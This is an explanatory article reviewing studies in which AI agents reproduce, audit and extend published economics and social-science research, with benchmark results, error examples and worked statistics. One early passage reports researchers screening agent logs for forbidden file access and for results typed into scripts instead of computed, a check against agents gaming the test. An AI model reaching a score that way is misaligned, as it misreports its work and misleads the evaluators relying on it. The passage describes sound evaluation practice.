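First, a language model reads the whole article and describes its methods, including the data, the filters and the regression behind each column of each table, but none of the findings. GPT-5-mini then copies the tables with only their labels, leaving every number blank. It also picks out the data files, in the least processed form available. The agent receives the description, the blank tables and the data, and writes a Python script to fill in each table. Ordinary code compares the filled-in tables with the published ones, cell by cell. Finally, for tables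 that match poorly, GPT-5.4 compares the agent's code with the original code and looks for the cause of each discrepancy.

The article and its replication package were on the same computer as the agents, but outside the folder that the agents were allowed to use. The researchers searched the logs for forbidden files and web addresses, and reran any attempt in which they found a leak. They also used a language model to look for results typed into the scripts instead of calculated from the data. It cleared 293 of 335 attempts. The other 42 had slightly lower grades on average, so typed-in numbers probably didn't inflate the scores.

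The 48 papers came from the Institute for Replication, whose checkers had already fully reproduced all of them with the original code. An agent that made all the right choices could therefore match a paper's published numbers, at least where its replication package contained all the data. Of the 48 papers, 29 appeared in economics journals and 19 in political science journals. Their 222 tables contain 5,149 regression coefficients.

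The test might have been too easy for two reasons. First, the description lists the regressions more neatly than most articles do. When the researchers tried a looser description in ordinary prose on ten of the papers, grades fell by only about a third of a step. Second, the models might have memorized the papers. In a separate test on ten economics papers, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did no worse on the five published after their training data ended, though that is a small sample. Memorizing the original code would also have been of limited use, because none of it was in Python.

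### How close the agents came

Kohler and colleagues tested seven combinations of model and scaffold. GPT-5.4 in OpenCode did best. Of the coefficients it produced, 91% had the same sign as the published ones, and over 80% were within the published 95% confidence intervals. The same model did worst on signs in another scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, where 78% matched, not much better than the 68% an agent would get by guessing that every coefficient is positive.

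These figures leave out the coefficients that an agent failed to produce. GPT-5.4 in OpenCode produced 81% of the coefficients, so it got the sign right about 74% of the time if missing ones count as failures. With the original code to run, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 93.4% of the tasks in SocSci-Repro-Bench correctly, although that test used different papers and a different measure.

The best combination also took more than twice as many actions as the others, ran longer and cost more. It is unclear whether this extra effort explains its lead. For a given paper, attempts that used twice as much text had grades 0.17 points higher on a five-point scale. When the researchers compared attempts by the same agent, the difference shrank to 0.10 points and could be due to chance.

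Some of the largest discrepancies came from differences in units, such as a table in dollars and a data file in cents, rather than real mistakes in the analysis. Unit differences accounted for most of the cases the researchers examined.

To see how much the results vary by chance, the researchers had Claude Code and Codex (with GPT-5.4) rebuild 20 of the papers three times each. More than 80% of the tables got grades within one step of each other. Individual coefficients were much less stable. In the revised version of the study, between 25% and 32% of the pairs of estimates for the same coefficient differed by more than 1.96 times the original standard error. An earlier version reported about half. A single rebuild that misses the published number is therefore weak evidence against the paper, because the same agent might match it on the next attempt.

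### Why a confidence interval is a loose test

Suppose an article reports a coefficient of 0.40 with a standard error of 0.10. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side:

0.40 ± 1.96 × 0.10 = 0.20 to 0.60 (rounded)

A result of 0.55 from an agent's code counts as inside the interval, although it is 37.5% larger than the published result. A result of 0.21, about half the published size, would also count.

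A confidence interval reflects that a different sample of people would have given a somewhat different estimate. A rebuild uses the same people, so this uncertainty doesn't apply. Any gap beyond rounding or random steps in the calculation must come from different data, different choices or a mistake. In the training course study, the interval around the published 0.08 runs from about 0.02 to 0.14. The corrected 0.06 is well inside it, so a checker who relied on the interval would miss that the economists had counted some people twice.

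The test is also easier to pass for studies with imprecise estimates. If the coefficient of 0.40 had a standard error of only 0.01, a rebuilt value of 0.43 would fail despite being just 7.5% larger.

Kohler and colleagues therefore also grade each number by its percentage difference from the published one. An A means within 2%, a B within 20%, a C within 40% and a D within 60%, while an E means a larger difference or the wrong sign. The 0.55 would get a C and the 0.43 a B. The best agents averaged an A on more than a fifth of the tables and at least a B on more than 60% of them.

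A table's average grade can hide its most important error. Each number is graded from A (5 points) to E (1 point), and a table needs an average of 4.5 for an A. If nine numbers are exactly right and the tenth, the main coefficient, gets an E for having the wrong sign, the average is 4.6 and the table gets an A.

A stricter measure would start from the paper's main claim and require the coefficient, standard error and number of observations all to match. The number of observations is often the quickest clue to what went wrong. If the article reports 4,300 records and the agent's code finds 4,000, the samples differ, however close the coefficients are.

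### Finding the cause of a discrepancy

GPT-5.4 could identify a specific cause for most of the discrepancies. The most common cause was that the article left out or contradicted something in the original code, followed by the agents' own mistakes. Missing data caused another substantial share, and some discrepancies arose because the agent started with an incomplete or wrong description of the methods.

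The omissions can be very small. One article didn't say which party code in its data meant Democrat. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code used 100, while GPT-5.4 in OpenCode used 200, which was correct. In another paper, the survey answers A4 and A5 indicated support for the Democrats, but Claude used A1 and A2. A third article reported an F-statistic without specifying which kind. Claude used the default in a Python library, while GPT-5.4 used the version that Stata calculates. Anyone who programs a vague theory faces the same problem, but here the original code contains the right answer.

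These examples also show why it is hard to count the failures that papers cause. The party codes led to a discrepancy only when the agent guessed wrong, so an agent that guessed better would make the same article look clearer than it is.

Deciding whether the paper or the agent caused a discrepancy is even harder. Kohler and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 reassess 334 discrepancies that GPT-5.4 had already classified. The table shows the share that each model attributed to the agent.

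| Agent that wrote the code | Judged by GPT-5.4 | Judged by Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in OpenCode | 16.0% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 22.7% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex in Codex | 23.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 38.7% | 45.2% |
| GLM-5 in OpenCode | 39.6% | 56.2% |
| GLM-5 in mini-SWE-agent | 35.9% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.4 in mini-SWE-agent | 50.0% | 68.2% |
| All agents | 32.6% | 44.6% |

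Claude attributed discrepancies to the agents more often than GPT-5.4 did, and the increase was about as large for other companies' models as for OpenAI's. So there is no clear sign that GPT-5.4 favored OpenAI's models. Under both judges, the two agents at the top of the table also caused a smaller share of their own discrepancies than most of the others did.

People also found it difficult to determine what caused the discrepancies. The researchers checked 53 discrepancies by hand and confirmed that 49 were meaningful, but accepted GPT-5.4's explanation of the cause for only 33 of those. When two of the researchers independently reviewed the same 27 cases, they gave the same verdict on the cause in 13.

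For one table in the study, the original R code used a specialised method to estimate how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, and several agents used something simpler. GPT-5.4, one of the two judges, called this the agent's mistake when Claude did it, but attributed a similar substitution by GPT-5.3 Codex to an omission in the article. Both judges attributed more than half of the discrepancies to something other than the agent, so the ranking of causes is probably right, but the exact shares are not reliable.

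Other evidence suggests that articles omit a lot. In Gao and Xiao's study, an agent picked out the four to six analytical choices that most threatened each paper's main claim. The authors had not mentioned 42% of these choices at all. One reason, Gao and Xiao suggest, is that authors may report only the checks a result passes if referees expect it to pass every one.

The agents' share of the mistakes will probably shrink as models improve. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Hughes, 2026) describes Faraday, a fairly small model trained to replicate papers. Faraday outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on replication tasks it had not seen in training. But training can't help a model determine which party the code 200 refers to if neither the article nor the data includes that information.

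Kohler and colleagues propose treating the code as the authoritative record of what the researchers did and the article as the explanation of why they did it. Agents could then check that the two agree. This seems sensible as long as the code isn't assumed to be right whenever they disagree. In the training course study, the article described one record per person, but the code used duplicate records. If the code always counted as correct, a checker would change the article to match the mistake.

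### Rebuilding the data as well

Unlike the agents in that study, Gao and Xiao's agents usually didn't have the authors' data. The 324 papers in Gao and Xiao's study all use one of 13 natural experiments, which are events, such as a new law, that affect some companies and not others, so researchers can compare the two groups. The agents, running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, found the authors' data or code for only 20 papers. For most of the rest, they had to assemble the data from financial databases, using the paper and any online appendix as a guide.

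Gao and Xiao counted a main estimate as reproduced if it had the published sign, was close to the published size and had a p-value of 0.10 or less. By this measure, the agents reproduced 128 of 305 estimates, or 42%. This success rate is lower than the one Kohler and colleagues found with older models, which is not surprising because the task was harder, the standard was stricter, and nobody had confirmed beforehand that the published results could be reproduced.

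A failure in this study can also have more causes. Database companies revise their records, so an agent that downloads company accounts in 2026 may get different figures from those the authors used years ago. For 77 papers, the agents had to substitute another source for at least part of the data. They succeeded 46 percentage points more often when they had found the authors' materials. That difference rests on only 20 papers, and authors who share their files may also do more careful work, but it suggests that many of the failures reflect missing information more than false findings.

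*An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) describes a larger project by Muravyev (2026), who used language models to reconstruct the main results of 1,328 articles from three finance journals. This project also worked from the underlying databases instead of replication packages. It then re-estimated 1,005 of the results on data from after the original study period. The paper gives the project's size but not how many results matched the published ones or held up in the later data, so its description mainly shows that work on this scale is now feasible.

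### What later data can test

Suppose researchers test 100 supposed patterns in share prices from 1990 to 2010, and none of them is real. At the usual 5% level, about five will look significant by chance. If the researchers publish those five, a careful rebuild will reproduce every one, because it uses the same data in which the chance patterns appeared. Data from 2011 to 2025 have different random variation, so each false pattern has only about a one in twenty chance of looking significant again.

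A result that fails on later data may still have been true in the period originally studied. Investors may have read the article and traded on the pattern until it disappeared, or the economy may have changed. Novy-Marx and Velikov (2025), in *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, cite evidence that only about half the predictive power of published stock-market signals persists outside the original data. That figure alone doesn't separate the loss due to false discoveries from the loss due to investors trading on real ones.

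Later data also can't reveal a flaw that both periods share, such as a poor measure of company debt. Some findings have no later data to test them. For example, one of Gao and Xiao's natural experiments is a 2005–2007 trial of rules on short selling (betting that a share price will fall), so the 2015 records contain no second trial to compare it with.

### Whether agents can find new data

Muravyev's articles drew on databases that continue to grow, so it was clear where to find the later data. For many other studies, someone has to look for new data or collect them. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could do this and carry out the rest of a replication. It used 39 claims from the social and behavioural sciences that human teams had already tested on new data. The teams had found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original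 for 20 of the 39 claims.

An agent received the paper and the claim, and first had to search the web for suitable data. Only 19 of the claims could be used for this part, since many of the others would have required a new experiment. For 12 of the 19 claims, GPT-5, the best of the four models tested, found at least one of the sources that the human team had used. It found all of the team's sources for only 3 claims. GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5-mini each found at least one source for 11 claims. On average, only about 7% of the links that GPT-5 returned led to the right sources.

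These numbers may understate the agents' ability, because a different but equally suitable dataset counted as wrong. All four models are also more than a year old. But finding only one of two necessary files is often useless. To study how local unemployment affects voting, for example, an agent would need both the election results and the unemployment figures.

The benchmark then gave the agent the correct data, regardless of what the agent had found. In the main test, it also supplied code, which the agent translated into Python where necessary. GPT-5 and o3 passed about 95% of the checks on running the analysis, as graded by GPT-4o. Their conclusions were less reliable. The table shows how often each model agreed with the human team on whether the claim had replicated.

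| Model | Agreed with the human team | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30 of 39 | 77% |
| o3 | 26 of 39 | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 24 of 39 | 62% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19 of 39 | 49% |

A program that always answered "replicated" would have scored 51%. Part of the problem was that converting the code to Python made it more likely to run but sometimes introduced mistakes that changed the numbers and therefore the conclusion. So a script that ran was not good evidence that the agent had understood the analysis.

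Nguyen and colleagues also had GPT-5 write its own code from the paper. It spent more time exploring the data, so its plans became more detailed, but its conclusions agreed less often with the human team's. Unlike the agents in the study by Kohler and colleagues, it could read the whole paper, including the original results. Access to those results matters less in a replication with new data, since copying the old number doesn't answer the question, but seeing them could still lead an agent to expect success.

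The test did not require the agents to complete a replication on their own. They never had to use the data they found, and for the 19 claims based on experiments, people had already run the new experiment. AUTO-PSYCH has since shown that an AI system can recruit participants online for simple judgements about coin flips. That would be little help with a claim about a school reform, for example, where collecting new data could mean finding schools willing to try the reform.

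## Checking thousands of economics articles

Apart from Muravyev's project in finance, the tests described so far covered a few hundred papers at most. In September 2026 Schwartz and colleagues released a working paper covering 4,452 economics articles. They downloaded every available replication package for articles published since 2000 in the five highest-ranked general economics journals: the *American Economic Review*, *Econometrica*, the *Journal of Political Economy*, the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* and the *Review of Economic Studies*.

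Isaiah Andrews and Jesse Shapiro are economists at MIT and Harvard. Matthew Schwartz appears to be the Harvard physicist who supervised Claude through a paper in *Vibe physics*. He worked on this project as a contractor for Anthropic, which sells language models and so benefits from evidence that they are useful. The paper states that Anthropic does not endorse its results or views.

The three wanted to know whether a language model, which combines software engineering with a broad knowledge of mathematics, could find improvements that specialists had missed. Their workflow gives a language model an article, its online appendix and its replication package, and proceeds in three stages:

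1. It reruns the original calculations, compares the results with the published ones, and tests how much they depend on small amounts of data.
2. It looks for faster or more accurate ways to do the same calculations.
3. It looks for an extension that the article did not contain.

The order matters because reproducing the published numbers also checks whether the software has interpreted the original code correctly. If it can't get the economists' 0.08 for the training course, there is little reason to trust its faster version or its extension.

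### What the 78% counts

The workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the 4,452 articles (78%), including their appendices. Each of these articles counts once, however many discrepancies the workflow found and whether they were in the main table or the appendix, so the percentage does not measure how many conclusions are wrong.

An article with many numbers can easily have at least one that doesn't match. Suppose an article and its appendix contain 300 numbers that the code should produce, and each has a 0.5% chance of not matching, independently of the others. The chance of at least one discrepancy is:

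1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ = 0.78

So the workflow would flag 78% of such articles even though 99.5% of their numbers matched. These inputs are invented, and the real share of mismatched numbers could be much higher. But readers can't tell from the count of flagged articles whether most articles contain a few small slips or many contain serious problems.

The table shows some discrepancies that a check of the training course study might find.

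| Published | Rerun | Possible cause | Effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 people | 3,998 people | The authors removed two records late on | None |
| Standard error of 0.030 | 0.031 | The calculation uses random draws | None |
| Gain of 0.08 | 0.06 | The table comes from an older script | The gain is a quarter smaller |
| Gain of 0.08 | −0.02 | The authors deposited the wrong data file | The package no longer supports it |

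Whether the second row counts depends on how close the rerun estimate must be to the published one. Xu and Yang required the two to be equal after rounding. Gao and Xiao accepted an estimate within 10% of the published one, or within half a unit of its last printed decimal. If the published gain is 0.08 and the rerun gives 0.073, it passes Gao and Xiao's rule but fails Xu and Yang's, because it rounds to 0.07.

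The choice of tolerance can greatly change how many discrepancies a check finds. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), a language model reanalysed published studies and produced a usable effect size for 169 of them. The model's effect size was within 0.05 of the published one in 24% of these studies and within 0.20 in 50%, so the discrepancy rate is 76% at the first tolerance and 50% at the second.

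These differences help explain why the workflow flagged so many articles, while the human teams led by Brodeur and colleagues could reproduce 85% of theirs. The human teams also worked on articles from 2022 and 2023, whereas many of the 4,452 were published before journals routinely had someone run the code.

The workflow itself probably caused some of the discrepancies. Gao and Xiao's agents failed to match the published estimate for 271 papers. A second agent audited their work on all 271 and found more than minor errors in 24, of which 14 passed after corrections. Gao and Xiao's agents usually had to rebuild the data, which leaves more room for mistakes than rerunning a package does. An AI auditor can miss errors too, and nobody could check 4,452 articles as closely as Schwartz checked one physics paper. He wrote in *Vibe physics* that Claude was "sloppy enough that I found domain expertise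 essential for evaluating its accuracy".

The figure of 3,460 is also provisional. Schwartz and colleagues use what they learn from individual cases to improve the workflow for the whole collection, which could remove false flags. The count could also rise, since the calculations for the appendices are less complete than those for the articles.

### How many flags are serious

The workflow is not meant to evaluate articles. Schwartz and colleagues separately had a language model assess how stable the conclusions were, but only for a sample of the articles. In other AI checks that graded problems by severity, only a small minority were serious.

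*AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes an article in *The Economist* about a check by Refine, a company that verifies research. Refine picked 100 papers at random from those that the top five economics journals accepted in the first nine months of 2026. Several AI models reviewed the papers, and a person looked over the results for serious errors. The review flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a grave error. The other problems concerned interpretation or inconsistencies between tables and text.

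The 10% figure comes from a sample of 100 papers, so the true share with a grave error could be anywhere from about 5% to 18%, even if every grade was right. The figure also doesn't apply directly to the 3,460 flagged articles, because Refine reviewed recent papers for many kinds of problem, while the workflow compared numbers in articles going back to 2000. But with 42 issues per paper and a grave error in only one paper in ten, a raw count of flags is a poor guide to whether a paper's conclusions hold.

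Gao and Xiao's agents, which audit AI-written code, show a similar pattern. After the last round, 108 findings that the agents had graded as serious remained unresolved. Of these, 14 could change an estimate, 33 affected only the statistical inference (such as standard errors), and 61 concerned diagnostics or documentation.

Grades from an AI also need checking. In November 2026 a widely shared post said that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in astrophysics papers and that its audit covered 50,000 papers. Durrett (2026), in *In defense of astrophysics*, points out that most of those papers were only screened for problems such as plagiarism and retractions. The 872 errors came from 659 papers that Claude examined in detail.

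Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist and a colleague of Durrett's, looked at a few of the claims about papers he knew. The first on the list was about a statement that simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the statement was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, so it was not an error. These cases show that an AI can call a disagreement over wording a major error, but they are too few, and too dependent on which papers Torrey knew, to show what share of the 872 is wrong.

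Authors may dispute such findings, as one did after an audit unrelated to Schwartz and colleagues. That audit appears on an anonymous website, *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*, which covers 138 papers by the two economists, who study inequality and taxes. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each audited every paper, and a third agent tried to refute the two models' findings. The site lists 2,035 problems, and the AI graded 147 of them (7%) as serious enough to change a headline number.

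Cowen publicised the site on his blog. Kelkar (2026) reports in *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* that Zucman called this a hit job and said that science was not done this way. Kelkar, a colleague of both economists at Berkeley, adds that the anonymous auditor shared no data or code, so nobody could check the audit. That objection seems right whether or not the individual claims are correct. Schwartz and colleagues say that their workflow is open source and plan to release it publicly. An author could then rerun the check and see which number failed to match.

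### Removing one unit of data

The first stage of the workflow also tests whether a result depends on very little data. The software removes a single unit, such as one person or one company, and recalculates the estimate. Giordano and colleagues proposed checks of this kind and demonstrated them on nine published articles. Schwartz and colleagues applied the idea to 1,908 articles. In 963 of them (about half), removing one unit changed a reported estimate by more than 100%.

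If an estimate changes by more than 100%, it has either switched sign or more than doubled. This happens easily when the estimate is close to zero. Suppose five people take course A and another five take course B, and the table shows how much each person's hourly pay changed, in dollars. Everyone in course B gained exactly five dollars more than their counterpart in course A.

| | Course A | Course B |
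|---|---|---|
| Changes in pay | 4, 1, 0, −1, −3 | 9, 6, 5, 4, 2 |
| Average change | 0.20 | 5.20 |
| Average without the first person | −0.75 | 4.25 |
| Difference | −0.95 | −0.95 |
| Difference as a share of the average | 475% | 18% |

Removing the first person lowers the average by 95 cents in both courses. The percentages differ only because the software divides by 0.20 in one case and by 5.20 in the other.

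Removing the first person doesn't overturn a finding for course A either. Its average of 0.20 has a standard error of 1.16, so it was never evidence that the course raised pay. Course B has the same standard error, but its gain remains clear without the first person.

Economists also report some estimates that they hope are close to zero. For example, they might compare the wages of people who took the training course with those of people who did not, before the course began, to show that the groups started out alike. If removing one person changes the difference in wages from 0.001 to −0.002, it has changed by 300%, but the groups are still practically the same. An article counts towards the 963 if just one of its estimates changes this much, so an article with more estimates has more chances to qualify.

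The test's result is more worrying when it overturns an article's main estimate and that estimate was clearly different from zero. In a study of 20 countries, each country is 5% of the data, and a single oil exporter could produce the whole effect. In a large sample, the test can reveal a data error. Suppose 4,000 people gained $2 an hour on average. Removing one person could bring the average to zero only if that person's recorded gain was $8,000 an hour, most likely because someone had typed a monthly salary into the hourly column.

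Dividing the change by the standard error instead of the estimate would avoid the problem with small numbers. Both courses would then score 0.8, which correctly shows that the first person matters equally in each. A reader would still want to know whether the article's main claim holds after the change.

The choice of equation can affect a finding as much as the data can. Andrews, Essig Aberg and Shapiro (2026) addressed this problem a month after the first paper, in *An LLM Workflow for Functional Form Sensitivity Analysis*. Functional form is the shape of the relationship that an equation assumes. In the training course study, using log wages assumes that the course raises everyone's pay by the same percentage, while using wages in dollars assumes that it raises everyone's pay by the same amount. If the gain appears in only one version, the finding depends on that assumption, even if no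 single person's data affects it.

### Doing the same calculation faster

In its second stage, the workflow tries to improve the original calculations in two ways. One is what Schwartz and colleagues call reimplementation, which keeps the method the same and changes only how the computer carries it out. This differs from the approach of Kohler and colleagues, who had agents write the code afresh from the article's description.

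For example, suppose a script calculates 4,000 people's yearly pay with a loop that handles one person at a time. In languages such as R and Python, the computer interprets the instruction again for every person. A vectorised version passes the whole column of data to a built-in routine that processes it at once. Compiling the code, which means translating it into machine instructions before it runs, also avoids this repetition.

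A reformulation changes the mathematics. Suppose a model of job searching assumes that a person receives two wage offers, each equally likely to be anywhere between $10 and $20 an hour, and takes the better one. An economist who needs the average of the better offer could simulate 10,000 pairs of offers, which would give an answer that is typically about two cents off. But there is an exact formula:

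average of the better offer = 10 + ⅔ × (20 − 10) = $16.67

The formula takes one line and has no simulation error. Replacing an approximation with an exact result in this way can improve both speed and accuracy, and Schwartz and colleagues report that reformulations often did.

Other reformulations use a better algorithm. For example, to find the average pay of 4,000 people with each person left out in turn, a program could add up the remaining 3,999 wages every time, which takes about 16 million additions. It could instead add up all the wages once and subtract each person's wage from that total, which takes about 8,000 additions and subtractions.

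| Type of improvement | Articles with an improvement | Articles with more than a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Reimplementation | 1,535 | 252 |
| Reformulation | 1,324 | 308 |

Some articles appear in both rows. In total, the workflow made a calculation more than ten times faster in 496 articles (11% of the collection), with similar or better accuracy.

These results are easier to verify than the discrepancies. Anyone can run the old and new code on the same data, time them and compare the output. Verification is harder when the new code gives a different answer because the old answer was an approximation. Someone then has to show that the new answer is more accurate, for example by running the old code with many more simulated draws and checking whether its answer moves towards the new one.

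The practical benefit depends on which calculation became faster. Reducing a weekend to a few hours would let an economist run many more robustness checks or estimate a model that was previously too slow to use, but reducing one second to a tenth of a second hardly matters. The rest of the code still takes as long as before, so if a calculation accounts for half of the running time, making it ten times faster saves only 45% of the total. The published articles already have their results, so the benefit goes mainly to people who reuse the code or learn from the changes.

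### Suggesting extensions

The third stage produced an extension for 923 articles, or 21%. Schwartz and colleagues required an extension to be absent from the original article and consistent with its goals and assumptions. For the training course, the workflow might calculate how many years of higher pay would cover its cost. It could not estimate what would happen if every unemployed person in the country took the course, because they might compete for the same jobs, and the original study included no assumptions about that.

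A language model will propose an extension to almost any article if asked, so the 21% figure suggests that the workflow's requirements ruled out many possible extensions. Economists may still not find the 923 extensions useful. Specialists in each subject would have to judge them, ideally without knowing whether a person or an AI proposed each one.

Extensions are also harder to check than faster code, because there is no published number to compare them with. An AI that tries many extensions will find some patterns by chance. If the training course had no effect, testing 20 independent groups of people would still produce at least one significant result 64% of the time. The software therefore needs to report every extension it tried.

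In *Merging LLMs and economics research*, a response to the project, Cowen (2026) predicted that in some cases the paper itself will eventually fade into the background. That could well happen for readers who only want the latest version of a number. But the data and code don't show why the economists thought that people who took the course were comparable with people who did not. The workflow's extensions keep that assumption, so their results are wrong if the assumption is wrong.

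## Finding errors that rerunning the code does not reveal

Schwartz and colleagues' workflow flagged 3,460 articles because at least one number did not match. An analysis can still be wrong even if every number matches, because rerunning the code repeats any mistakes the authors made.

### Wrong results that reproduce perfectly

Sometimes the mistake is in the code. *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2025) describes a published study of terrorism in 28 European Union countries. The study's data on attacks covered only EU members, so countries that joined partway through the period had no records for the years before they joined. The code filled these gaps with zeros, so it treated years with missing data as years without attacks.

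A regression can also estimate something other than what the text describes. In a 2021 article, Enrico Moretti studied whether inventors produce more patents in larger clusters, meaning cities where many other people work in the same field. One table measures patent quality by the logarithm of citations. The code first adds 0.00001 to keep patents with no citations. The logarithm of 0.00001 is −11.5, while that of 1 is 0 and that of 10 is 2.3, so the regression treats the step from no citations to one as five times as large as the step from one to ten. No reader would guess this from the text. The appendix to Wiebe's comment on the article, *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, adds 1 instead and corrects the adjustment for coauthors. With these changes, the estimated effect of cluster size on citations goes from positive to negative.

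In other cases the code does what the text says, but the comparison can't support the causal claim. Suppose the economists who studied the training course compare only people in the same occupation. If the course raises pay by helping people into better-paid occupations, this comparison removes part of the gain they want to measure. According to Wiebe, Moretti's article makes a similar mistake by controlling for the size of inventors' teams. Large clusters may lead to more patents partly because they make larger teams possible. To notice this, a checker has to think about how clusters affect inventors.

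### Teams with and without ChatGPT

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, PNAS, 2026) reports an experiment that compared how well people and AI find such errors. The experiment involved 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, at seven events between February and November 2024.

The organisers randomly grouped people who used the same software (Stata or R) into teams of about three, then randomly assigned each team to one of three ways of working. In 33 teams, people worked without AI. Another 35 teams could use ChatGPT as much as they liked. The last 35 had to get ChatGPT to do the work and were not supposed to read the article, code or data themselves. They uploaded the files, asked ChatGPT what to do, and could run code on their own computers only if ChatGPT had supplied it. The organisers relied on these teams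 to follow the rules honestly.

Each team received one of 12 published studies and had seven hours to reproduce a few results, look for coding errors, and propose and run two robustness checks. The organisers had already reproduced the chosen results, so a team's failure to do so could not be due to a faulty replication package. They also knew of errors in each study that nobody had made public, so ChatGPT could not have drawn on published accounts of them. They classed an error as major if it could in theory affect the claims being tested.

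| | People alone | People with ChatGPT | ChatGPT directed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% (31 of 33) | 91% (32 of 35) | 37% (13 of 35) |
| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

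The 37% is the closest the experiment came to a rate for AI working alone, but it is weak evidence about current agents. The models were GPT-4 and GPT-4o, used in a chat window. ChatGPT could run Python, but the original code was in Stata or R, so people often had to run code themselves and report the results. In focus groups the following year, members of these teams described mounting frustration and long rounds of debugging. Brodeur and colleagues call the figure a lower bound. Claude Code's 93.4% in the 2026 test by Alizadeh and colleagues came from different papers, but it suggests that most of the gap in reproduction has closed.

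Teams with ChatGPT found fewer than half as many major errors as teams without it, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006 after adjusting for team members' skills and other factors). The teams without AI varied widely, though, and their lead came mainly from those using Stata. The differences in minor errors could easily be due to chance. No group did well, and teams missed 85% of the known errors on average.

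The counts involve some judgement. In the January 2025 draft, the teams without AI found the most minor errors, averaging 1.42 per team, against 0.94 for the teams with ChatGPT. The published version reverses that order for the same teams, presumably because the researchers reclassified some errors. The ranking on major errors is the same in both versions.

### Ten problems in one article

Michael Wiebe found ten problems in Moretti's article and later tested newer models on it. In *Moretti replication published in AER*, he explains that the two most serious problems undermine the evidence that large clusters cause more patenting. One is in an event study that follows inventors before and after they move to another city. Wiebe found that the regression did not use the change in cluster size that comes from moving.

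The second mistake concerns an instrument, a stand-in for cluster size. It is based on inventors in other cities, so local events such as a subsidy should not affect it. The code calculates yearly changes by subtracting the previous row of the data from the current one, which works only if the rows are sorted by city. Otherwise the row before Boston in 2005 might be Denver in 2004, and the "change" would be the difference between two cities. When Wiebe corrected both mistakes, neither test showed a clear effect.

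*Can AI do replications?* tests GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and the research-checking service Refine. The two GPT models received a lot of help. For each problem, GPT-5.2 received the article and only the relevant code files, while GPT-5.4 could open all the files in every session. The prompt asked whether each method was sound and whether the code implemented it correctly. Its example of a fatal flaw was code that fails when some people have no records for some years, which is the cause of one of the ten problems. Refine doesn't accept a prompt, so it had to review the whole article and code at once.

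Wiebe graded each answer out of ten.

| Problem | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument calculated from unsorted data | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Merges that produce a different dataset on each run | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Four groups of cluster sizes forced to share one baseline | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Previous row treated as the previous year | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Citations measured wrongly | 7 | 4 | 1 |
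| Gaps in inventors' records only partly filled | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong measure of cluster size in a test of cluster quality | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Event study that doesn't use the effect of moving | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Team size wrongly used as a control | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Misunderstanding of what a change of time unit can test | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Average | 5.8 | 5.9 | 2.3 |

The merges are the only problem in the table that a rerun could reveal. They cause the article's main estimate to appear as 0.0676 in one place, 0.0669 in another and 0.0662 in a third.

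Both GPT models did worse when the problem was mainly in the method. They averaged 4.3 and 4.7 on the three problems of this kind (the event study, the control for team size and the time unit), compared with 6.4 each on the other seven. They also missed different things, so it would be worth asking both. Taking the better GPT grade for each problem gives an average of 7.2, but part of that gain is luck, because GPT-5.2 missed the shared baseline this time after finding it in an earlier attempt.

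These grades probably overstate how well the models would do on an unfamiliar article. Wiebe had already found the suspicious results and, for GPT-5.2, the code behind them. He writes that only he knew what the problems were, but according to *The Effect of High-Tech Statistical Analysis on the P-values of Top Researchers* (2026), a statistics blog had covered his criticism a couple of years earlier, so the models may have read some of it. On the other hand, he was testing how well they reasoned about the text and code, and an agent that could run the code might notice the unsorted cities as soon as it printed a few rows.

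Models do less well when nobody tells them where to look. In *SCICOQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) gave 22 language models complete papers and code and asked them to find every place where the code departed from the described method. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of 92 real discrepancies, most of them in computer science. The models had particular trouble when the code did something important that the paper left out. The 0.00001 added in Moretti's table on citations is an example.

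### Flaws in economic theory

Papers in economic theory often have no data, and their results depend on proofs. In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, Toda (2026) tested AI models on four published papers containing flaws that he had helped to identify or correct. The most famous is Jean Tirole's 1985 paper on asset bubbles, which has more than 2,000 citations. Its error went uncorrected until Toda and a colleague published a counterexample in May 2026.

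Tirole argues in his proof that once a certain quantity has shrunk to zero, the interest rate must approach a particular long-run value. His assumptions guarantee this only if the rate is already close to that value. If the rate is further away, the economy could instead run down its capital while the interest rate rises without limit, and the proof does not rule this out.

Toda first asked each model whether the key result or its proof was correct. The table shows the first answers.

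| Paper | Gemini | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tirole (1985) | Proof is sound | Result is correct | Some gaps, but result is correct |
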